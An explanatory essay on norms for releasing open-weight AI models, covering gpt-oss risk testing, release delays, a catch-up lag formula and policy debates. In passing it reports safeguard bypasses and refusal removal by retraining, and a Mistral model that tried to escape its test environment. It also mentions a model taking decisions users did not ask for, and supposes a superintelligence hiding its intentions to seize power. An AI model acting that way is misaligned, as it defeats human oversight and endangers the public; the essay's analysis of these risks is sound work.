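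Three outside reviewers, including the evaluation group METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, examined the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent. OpenAI chose the reviewers and made the final decision itself, but it described the general approach publicly, so other developers can repeat it.

The test could still have understated the danger. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, and a determined group might do better with more data or better tools. They also did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. OpenAI had also roughly halved some of its other biology data, but this seems to have provided little protection, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar model without that reduction.

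### Marginal risk

OpenAI also considered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, meaning the harm it would enable beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. The company gave marginal risk more weight than it had for its closed models because it could not intervene after release.

The result depended on what rivals released while OpenAI was testing. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with a version of DeepSeek's R1, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better on biology tasks. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, which were both competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. OpenAI cited both when it concluded that its own model would not significantly advance the state of the art.

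OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss in June 2025 but delayed it until after another company released Kimi K2 in July. The delay made the release look safer without any change to the model, because the same weights would have had a larger marginal risk in June, before Kimi K2 was available.

Comparing a new model with the best existing open model is a sound way to judge what one release adds, but a weak basis for a norm. Suppose a score of 80 on some test marks a dangerous ability, the best open model scores 70, and every developer considers an improvement of three points acceptable. Four developers releasing in turn would reach 73, 76, 79 and 82, so the fourth would cross the line even though no developer added more than three points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this outcome and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model is regardless of what else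 exists. In the example, a fixed limit of 80 would have stopped the fourth release. OpenAI considered absolute risk when it applied its rule about the High level to gpt-oss.

Once one developer ignores a fixed limit on the capabilities of open-weight models, the others lose users and income by respecting it, and their restraint does little to protect the public. The developer least willing to wait can therefore set the level for everyone. To work, a norm would have to include every company able to make the first open-weight release at a dangerous level.

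Developers can also disagree about which tools count as already available. Wallace and colleagues included a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model. Counting closed models makes almost any open release look harmless, because open models usually trail them. But the owner of a closed model can block the trick or close the attacker's account.

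Test scores also don't reflect how easily people can run a model. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as the larger gpt-oss. A release can therefore add risk even if it only matches an existing model's score, because more people can afford to use it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison left this out, which made gpt-oss seem to add less risk than it did. They also retrained gpt-oss but not its rivals, which had the opposite effect.

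### From service to weights: Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), says the company was working with hosting companies and maintainers of open-source software to make the model run reliably. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July with a technical report and some of its training software, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

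Hosting companies did need time to prepare. According to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and its files take up 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips. During those 11 days, outside developers could not inspect or modify the model themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot was also its only supplier. A short wait like this can benefit a company commercially whether or not the wait has a safety purpose.

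Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026, according to Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026), and planned to release the weights on 27 October. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that cyber security experts and government authorities were to test a version with fewer safety restrictions before the weights came out. Testing that version is more useful for an open-weight model than testing one with all its safeguards on, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

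Mistral released the weights on 29 October, 23 days after the preview. It said the released version was an upgrade, and that tests with governments and corporate users had helped improve its performance, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. This leaves open whether the testers found anything dangerous or could have stopped the release. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, did say that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that the company had expected and prevented this.

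Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said Large 4 was better than Chinese models in some respects, "including cyber", but did not name the models or the tests. Mistral presented this as a selling point. By the standard of marginal risk, it is a reason for caution, because if the claim is true, the release gave attackers something they could not already download.

Three weeks is long enough for a company to find out what its model can do. But even if both companies had used the whole wait for safety, the organisations at risk could have done little to prepare in that time. Microsoft's toxin researchers took ten months to develop and distribute their repair, and open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November.

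### What other developers disclose about safety

OpenAI published far more about gpt-oss than Z.ai did about GLM-5.2. Z.ai released no safety framework for that model and did not answer TechCrunch's questions, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In a safety framework, a company states which abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

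A model's refusals show how much effort its developer has put into safeguards, but an attacker who has the weights can train the refusals away, as with gpt-oss. DeepSeek also trained R1 to give harmless answers, but it cannot stop anyone from undoing that training. Closed models have weak safeguards too. Researchers at the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though both companies can still repair those safeguards.

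Moonshot's launch announcement for K3 lists three limitations, none of which concerns deliberate misuse: the model can become unstable if software drops its earlier reasoning, it sometimes makes decisions the user did not ask for, and it is less pleasant to use than the best closed models.

Mistral has released a separate safeguard called Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral AI (2026) claims that it outperforms models up to seven times its size. Shieldstral can help a company that wants to run an open-weight model responsibly, but an attacker can leave it out.

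In 2019, several developers held back their full-size copies of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the original. Open-weight developers in 2025 and 2026 have been less willing to wait. The clearest case of a delay over a possible dangerous capability is OpenAI's postponement of gpt-oss in July 2025, and OpenAI released the model after its tests came out well. Moonshot and Mistral also released their weights within two days of the dates they had announced.

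### Why developers give their weights away

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were out, other companies could run the model for customers Moonshot could not serve. Mistral, for instance, sells access to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Chinese developers also see openness as a way to attract more users, according to Chen in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required very large commercial users to display the model's name, which gave the company free advertising.

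A developer can release a model's weights and still sell access to the model. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, which Axios puts near the price of Anthropic's mid-range models. But a developer that has built its business on open weights would lose users to open rivals if it alone began to hold models back.

Governments have their own reasons to encourage openness. The Beijing city government promoted K3 on its website in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. Open weights offer Europe independence. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) describes Large 4 as a model that organisations can run on their own servers, and Stock argued that nobody can cut off users who have the weights. The fear of being cut off has some basis, since the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access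 to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 earlier in the year. Stock also conceded that once a model is out, "it's impossible to contain access".

Closed developers also have commercial interests. Mensch called American AI executives' warnings of an existential threat self-serving. Scientific American reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that "full AI communism" could follow if open-weight models came to dominate. A company that sells closed models would benefit if its open rivals had to wait, so those rivals have reason to distrust a norm that closed labs design.

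Some companies release the weights of some models and keep others closed. Meta has a closed model, Muse Spark, and an open-weight one, Muse Glimmer. According to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025), OpenAI published gpt-oss but kept its most valuable technology secret. When it released gpt-oss, OpenAI was already treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. It thus offered the more dangerous system only as a service and released weights only below the High level, roughly as a publication norm would require. But it also kept o3 closed despite rating it below High, so danger was not its only reason for withholding weights.

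Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, faster than a hospital can. Both may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has skilled engineers that most hospitals lack.

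### What governments ask of open releases

The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open models. American and British government testers do examine open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. However, nobody can reverse an open-weight release, so a review can change what a developer publishes only if it comes before the weights are out. In June 2026, Andrew Strait of AISI said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, notes that such a short lag could complicate regulators' efforts, at a time when financial regulators were asking for more information about frontier models.

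The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0* lists the predecessor of Large 4 in this category. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless they are among the most powerful models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act does not set a waiting period between a model's launch and the release of its weights.

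Graham Webster of Stanford told TechCrunch that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. President Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing "human control" over AI. Chinese developers therefore have official encouragement to publish and, if Webster is right, comparatively little pressure to test for the dangers that worry American and British agencies.

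An agreement between the US and China could change this. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by participants in an unofficial US-China dialogue, Chan proposes joint safety guidelines for hacking, chemistry and biology to stop criminals and terrorists from seeking out whichever country's models have the weakest restrictions. He also suggests that the two governments share information about people who try to misuse AI and set up an emergency hotline.

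Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese participants, supports cooperation on specific dangers and suggests starting with small steps, such as basic safeguards in both countries on how models answer chemical and biological questions. But he opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion", which he thinks could hold back poorer countries and widen the technology gap. A narrow limit on publishing models with a proven dangerous ability might be compatible with his position. Chan's guidelines deal mainly with what models will answer, and anyone with the weights can train those restrictions away. To slow the spread of dangerous open-weight models, the two countries would also have to agree on when developers should withhold the weights.

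## The disagreement over how much delay norms could add

Nobody has yet tried a norm that covers every developer who could be first to release an open-weight model with dangerous capabilities, so estimates of the delay it could add are based on reasoning about how followers catch up. A simple calculation suggests that keeping methods secret would add between two weeks and three months, and much more in the rarer case where followers lack one essential idea. People who accept those figures can still disagree about whether such a short delay is worth the drawbacks.

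### How long a follower needs

The following calculation is illustrative, and its inputs are round numbers. Suppose a leading lab trains a model with a dangerous capability. At that moment, a follower has a fraction f of the computing power the leader used. The follower's computing power grows g-fold each year as it buys chips. Meanwhile, the computing power needed for that capability falls e-fold each year as researchers find more efficient methods. (Here e is only a label for that rate, not the mathematical constant.)

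After t years the follower has f × g^t of the leader's original computing power, and needs only 1/e^t of it. The follower catches up when these are equal, which happens at

t = ln(1/f) / ln(g × e).

If the follower starts with a tenth of the leader's computing power, and g and e are both 3, it needs 12.6 months. If secrecy cuts e from 3 to 2, the follower needs 15.4 months, so secrecy adds 2.8 months of delay.

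Even complete secrecy would have a limited effect in this model, because a follower that found no efficiency gains would still catch up in about 25 months by buying chips. g and e have the same effect in the formula, so export controls that cut the growth of the follower's computing power from 3 to 2 would add the same 2.8 months to the lag. Cutting both g and e from 3 to 2 would raise the lag to about 20 months.

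Estimates of e differ by a factor of 20. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, which makes e about 3. A later estimate is about 6. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) considers how quickly developers reduce the computing needed for a capability that someone has already reached, and estimates of this catch-up rate run from 16 to 60.

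At these higher rates, the effect of secrecy depends on whether it cuts e by a third, as in the example, or makes each improvement take about 1.6 times as long to reach followers. Both descriptions fit the example's fall from 3 to 2. The table keeps f at a tenth and g at 3.

| e | Lag without secrecy | Lag if secrecy cuts e by a third | Lag if improvements arrive 1.6 times as slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
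| 3 | 12.6 months | 15.4 months | 15.4 months |
| 6 | 9.6 months | 11.1 months | 12.4 months |
| 16 | 7.1 months | 8.0 months | 9.7 months |
| 60 | 5.3 months | 5.8 months | 7.5 months |

If secrecy cuts e by a third, the gain shrinks to about two weeks at the highest rate. If it slows every improvement in proportion, the gain stays between two and three months. No one has a good measurement of how secrecy changes e, so choosing between these columns is a guess.

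A gain of two or three months would be noticeable but modest. For cyberattack capabilities, it would return the lag to roughly the six to ten months that AISI measured for open-weight models released during most of 2025.

### Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5

The formula fits GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 poorly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, about 11 times the 5.8 × 10^24 that Moonshot used for the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scores 150.0, a difference well within the uncertainty of either score. Kimi K2.5 came out 5.7 months after GPT-5.

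Moonshot's figure is for the model it eventually trained, so it already includes any chips the company added while catching up. Better methods alone must therefore account for the elevenfold difference. Making up that difference would take 27 months if e were 3, and would still take seven months if e were 60. To match the real lag, e would have to be about 170.

Some of the misfit may come from the data. Epoch marks its estimate of the computing used for GPT-5 as speculative, and an e of about 17 would fit if OpenAI used only a third of that amount. The dates are release dates, and OpenAI may have held its finished model longer than Moonshot did. Moonshot may also have matched GPT-5 on public benchmarks but not on unfamiliar work, a pattern seen with other open-weight developers.

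The formula also assumes that the leader used no more computing than it needed. Epoch's estimate of the computing used for xAI's Grok 4, again a speculative one, is 86 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5, yet Grok 4 scores slightly lower. A follower can avoid repeating the leader's unnecessary computing as well as its experiments.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, could explain much of the rest. It lets a developer benefit from computing that someone else paid for and that does not appear in the developer's own total. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They did not prove it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

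The formula is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. If followers learn mainly from a closed model's answers, withholding papers will hardly change e, but restricting access to the model might change it a lot. In the illustration, reducing e from 60 to 6 would lengthen the lag from 5.3 months to 9.6, a larger increase than any in the table.

### When followers lack one idea

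The calculation assumes that a follower can always make up for weaker methods with more computing power. But a follower may sometimes need an idea it does not have, and the lag is then the time to rediscover that idea plus the time to train a model with it. Rethink Priorities' estimate for GPT-3 was six months, with a range of one to 18 months, which gives a sense of how unpredictable rediscovery is.

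Suppose a follower has enough computing power to catch up in 5.3 months, and training a model takes three months once the follower has the idea. If it rediscovers the idea in one month, computing power is still the main obstacle and secrecy adds no delay. If rediscovery takes 18 months, the lag is 21 months, of which secrecy accounts for nearly 16.

Secrecy about methods resembles insurance in that it usually helps little but occasionally helps a lot. Suppose that one dangerous capability in five depends on an idea that secrecy can protect, so secrecy delays its spread by a year, and that secrecy delays the other four by only two weeks each. The average delay is 2.8 months, but most of that comes from the one capability delayed by a year.

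There is little recent evidence of such ideas. OpenAI hid how it trained o1, and DeepSeek had a working method within about four months. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general improvements, so it had no special technique to protect. Ideas are also harder to contain than models, because an employee who changes jobs can remember the one experiment that worked, while Mythos-class weights would fill many disks.

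### The case for strict limits

Some strategists want to hold dangerous capabilities back for much longer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals can deter states because states have much to lose, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to keep these capabilities out of their hands.

They propose to do this by controlling chips, protecting information and putting safeguards on the models that companies sell. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence naming each buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed at the location the buyer had declared. Software built into a chip could report the chip's location and disable the chip if someone smuggled it abroad. In the formula, such controls lower both the follower's starting share of computing and its growth.

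Their proposals on information come closest to a publication norm. They count research ideas as well as weights among the secrets that AI companies should protect. They also want countries to agree never to release the weights of models above certain levels of capability, such as that of an expert virologist. In their view, publishing the weights of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because a superpower would probably guard them, while publication would give terrorists permanent access.

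This argument is strongest for biology, where one successful attack could kill enormous numbers of people. Even a few months in which nobody can download a model with an expert virologist's skills are therefore valuable. The argument is weaker where attackers already do similar harm by other means and the new model mainly makes them faster.

### Toner's case for a short delay

Helen Toner agrees that bad actors may soon get dangerous help from AI, but she thinks that trying to prevent this indefinitely would fail and would threaten freedom.

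A frontier target is whichever models are the most advanced at the time. Training them takes ever more money and chips, so only a few companies can do it, and governments can keep track of those companies. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. The first model with that ability may be extremely expensive to train, but the price of matching it then falls until many people can afford it.

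Bernardi and colleagues give GPT-3 as an example of such a fall. One estimate put its computing cost at no less than $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If so, the cost fell about threefold each year, partly because hardware got cheaper. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing than GPT-3 took.

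Under the lag formula, with g and e both at 3, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing catches up in about one year, one with a hundredth in about two, and one with a thousandth in just over three. A government that wanted to suppress a capability for three years would therefore have to watch every developer with at least about a thousandth of the leader's computing.

In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Helen Toner*, Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could begin with a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to visit farmhouses, because a few acres of soil would contain enough uranium for a tiny bomb.

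She still favours modest delay because it lengthens the adaptation buffer, the period in which society can prepare. In 2025 she thought that buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to give such help.

Toner's disagreement with the strict position is fairly small. She criticises Hendrycks and his co-authors for wanting to prevent proliferation indefinitely. But in the April 2025 version of their paper, they concede that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and present it as a way to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. She also finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two. The remaining dispute is over how much surveillance and control a longer delay would justify.

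One objection to Toner's argument is that the frontier matters because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner accepts that this can work in some cases, but thinks defenders need much more than a better model and that the tools have to reach ordinary operators. Her argument is only about people misusing AI, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. She thinks chip controls may make sense for that problem because they target the frontier.

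### The case that delay is not worth much

Supporters of open models claim that restrictions no longer cause much delay and, separately, that open release does defenders more good than harm.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) makes the first claim. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren infers that the agencies no longer think anyone can reserve these abilities for well-meaning users. That may be true of the abilities open-weight models had by June 2026, but a norm could still delay the next one, such as the reliable exploit writing that Kimi K3 still lacked in July.

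In support of the second claim, Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give defenders the same kind of tools that attackers can get, and that these tools would otherwise belong to a few rich organisations. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tested its models' hacking abilities, thinks AI has so far favoured defenders, for instance by helping them find bugs in bulk and monitor networks. But he also expects governments to turn open-weight models into cyber weapons through further training, according to ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*.

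Saxe's two views are compatible if the benefit to defenders has come first and the more dangerous uses take longer to develop. The early record would then be weak evidence of the eventual balance. Toner similarly replies to people who expect AI to help defenders in the end that society could go through a dangerous period first. A teenager can use a new model on the day it appears, while the operators of a power grid have to work through very old software and decide when they can safely interrupt service.

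Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* separates the dangers by whether society can safely wait for evidence before acting. A superintelligent AI planning to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, so waiting for proof would be foolish. Criminals with open-weight models would cause visible damage, perhaps billions of dollars' worth, on top of the hacking that already happens every day. On this view, governments could wait for evidence before restricting models that hack. The argument is less convincing for biology, where the first visible evidence might be an epidemic.

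### Lambert's reassessment

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, rejected much of the alarm over open weights in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April 2026 post in his newsletter, Interconnects. But he admitted that an open model as capable as Mythos posed a harder question than earlier scares, because weaknesses in digital infrastructure were more tangible than the biological risks people had discussed around GPT-4.

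In the autumn he went further, writing that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents and thought a leak would be bad for society, but he thought it would probably accelerate existing risk without causing a sudden jump. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the dangerous level and that, more than a month after its weights were released, there was little public sign of change.

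A wave of disclosures that people called Black October followed. On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it, and reminded readers that he was not a cyber security expert. He conceded that he should have explained what he meant by "fine", and should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had reasonably predicted a new period of instability. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software.

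He still thought the podcaster Rob Wiblin had exaggerated in saying that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. He found the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of chaos more reasonable, though the chaos had so far been confined to people running large digital products. He also pointed out that finding an exploit, as Epoch AI did with GLM-5.3 in Firefox, is only one step in an attack.

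The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are a poor test of what would have happened in April, though Lambert is right that predictions of disaster should be open to refutation. By the time GLM-5.3 was released, defenders had used Mythos Preview for months to find and repair flaws, a head start that Fasano and colleagues emphasise. Attackers with Mythos in April would have faced software without those repairs. How much this matters is uncertain, since open-source maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws reported to them. A month or two is also a short time for a serious attack to be planned, carried out and discovered.

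### When publication helps attackers more

Much of this dispute assumes that openness has the same effect in AI as in computer security, where researchers commonly publish the flaws they find. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe challenged that assumption in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They asked when publishing a piece of research would help attackers more than defenders, and identified several conditions that affect the answer:

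- whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway
- how well attackers and defenders can each understand and apply it
- how much effort publication would bring to finding a solution
- whether a good solution exists
- how easily the solution can reach everyone who needs it

Publishing an ordinary software flaw often does well on these tests. Attackers may already know of the flaw, the maker can usually write a patch, and an update can deliver it to millions of computers. Publication also pressures a slow company to act. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI research may lack these advantages, because some harmful uses exploit weaknesses in people or institutions that nobody can patch.

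The last condition helps explain why Microsoft's toxin team could finish its repair in private while Project Glasswing left a long backlog. Both projects, though, had flaws to repair. If a lab published a cheaper way to train a model that designs pathogens, the paper would give vaccine makers little they could use.

The framework also supports publishing some information early. A lab might publish how often its model succeeds at an attack, tell affected companies which flaws it found, and withhold the training method. Defenders can act on the success rate and the flaws, while a rival developer would gain most from the training method. One objection is that even news of a success shows rivals where to invest, as seems to have happened with GPT-3 and o1. A lab therefore has to judge whether the warning will help defenders more than it helps rivals catch up.

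### Compliance and leaks

Small risks of non-compliance add up across developers. Suppose five developers could publish the first model with a dangerous ability, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding it back. The chance that all five do so is only 59%.

Developers' recent conduct gives some support to both sides. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. This suggests that even a developer committed to open weights accepts some duty to wait. But when Anthropic's researchers tried simple techniques on the released model, they got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes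 with Z.ai, but anyone with the weights can repeat the test.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that rivals have cooperated before when it was in their interest. The United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and later paid to secure dangerous materials in Russia. Neither the American nor the Chinese government would gain if a terrorist could get expert virology help from a model on a laptop. This is a good reason to expect agreement on biology, but a weaker reason to expect it on hacking, where a government may see the same open-weight model as an export success, a tool for its own defenders and a useful weapon.

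Leaks are another difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies can protect weights against terrorists and disaffected employees, but not against the most capable states. Security against those states could take years to build, and American labs would lose many of their researchers, since more than a tenth of the researchers at most of these labs are Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore accept that a superpower may steal a model. Their lower standard of security works only if the treaty does, because a company in that country could publish the stolen model, or one of its own that used the stolen ideas, unless its government had agreed to the ban.

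Companies could make theft less attractive. One suggestion is for labs to say they have put hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not they have, so that a thief could never safely rely on the model. But such measures protect weights better than ideas, and a leaked idea can quickly undo years of secrecy.

### Would defenders use the time?

Extra months help only if someone uses them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking lag in cyber capabilities leaves defenders less time to prepare. It is less clear that lengthening the lag by a few months would make them much safer.

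Between May and November 2026, open-source maintainers patched roughly 100 a month of the flaws Anthropic had reported. At that pace, an extra 2.8 months would let them fix about 280 more, or 6% of the reported flaws still open in November. If they fixed the most dangerous ones first, they could remove more than 6% of the risk from those flaws. But funding maintainers might achieve more than 2.8 months of secrecy, and would not depend on any developer's restraint.

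The value of a delay also depends on when specific defensive work will finish. If synthesis companies need ten months to repair their screening and an open model is eight months away, a three-month delay could let them finish first. The same delay would hardly matter to a utility that needs four years to replace its control systems. A norm could account for this by tying each delay to a specific piece of defensive work with a deadline, instead of using the same period for everything.

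Toner responds to sceptics that preparation should not wait for the most advanced models. Governments can track likely terrorists and help water companies install existing security tools now. In cyber security, she thinks the main task is to provide products that operators who know little about AI can use immediately. These measures would still be useful if the delay were shorter than expected. Their weakness is that governments often find it politically easier to announce a restriction than to pay for years of maintenance.

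### What secrecy costs

Restrictions slow useful work too. In *Open Language Models*, an October lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gave scientific progress as one reason to support open models and argued that AI needs more openness for safety as well as innovation. Researchers who want to examine a model's internal workings generally need its weights. Those without access must study an older model or take a job at the lab. A norm that delays attackers therefore also delays independent safety researchers, unless the lab makes an exception for them.

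Supporters of restrictions reply that labs can make such exceptions. Hendrycks and his co-authors would give virologists access to hazardous capabilities after checking who they are, much as suppliers check the buyers of dangerous biological materials. This helps established scientists more than outsiders. Saxe objects in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that tighter rules make it harder for start-ups and independent researchers to build new tools for defenders. A vetting system could reserve places for them, but its operators would still have to identify promising people without institutional backing.

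Secrecy also concentrates power in the companies that hold the models and the governments that regulate them. The US order suspending access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer (Hendrix 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). Security leaders organised by Stamos asked the government to reverse the order, arguing that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. Defenders who relied on the models suddenly lost access, which could not have happened if they had the weights on their own machines.

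How much a publication norm concentrates power depends on how long and how broad the restriction is. A norm that delays open-weight developers by only three months extends the leading labs' exclusive control of a capability by the same three months. A permanent ban on open models above some capability level would concentrate power far more, because it would cover a growing share of useful AI as the technology improved. People who fear concentrated power therefore have more reason to oppose permanent bans than short, narrow delays with a fixed end.

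The hardest drawback to avoid is the loss of outside scrutiny. Toner wants to narrow the gap between what AI companies know and what everyone else knows, since society cannot prepare for abilities it has not heard of. A lab could meet much of this need by publishing test results and letting outside evaluators check them, while keeping its weights and methods secret. Labs that keep their work secret for commercial reasons have no duty to do this, so a norm that required labs to disclose what their models can do, and restricted only the means of copying them, could leave the public better informed than it is now.
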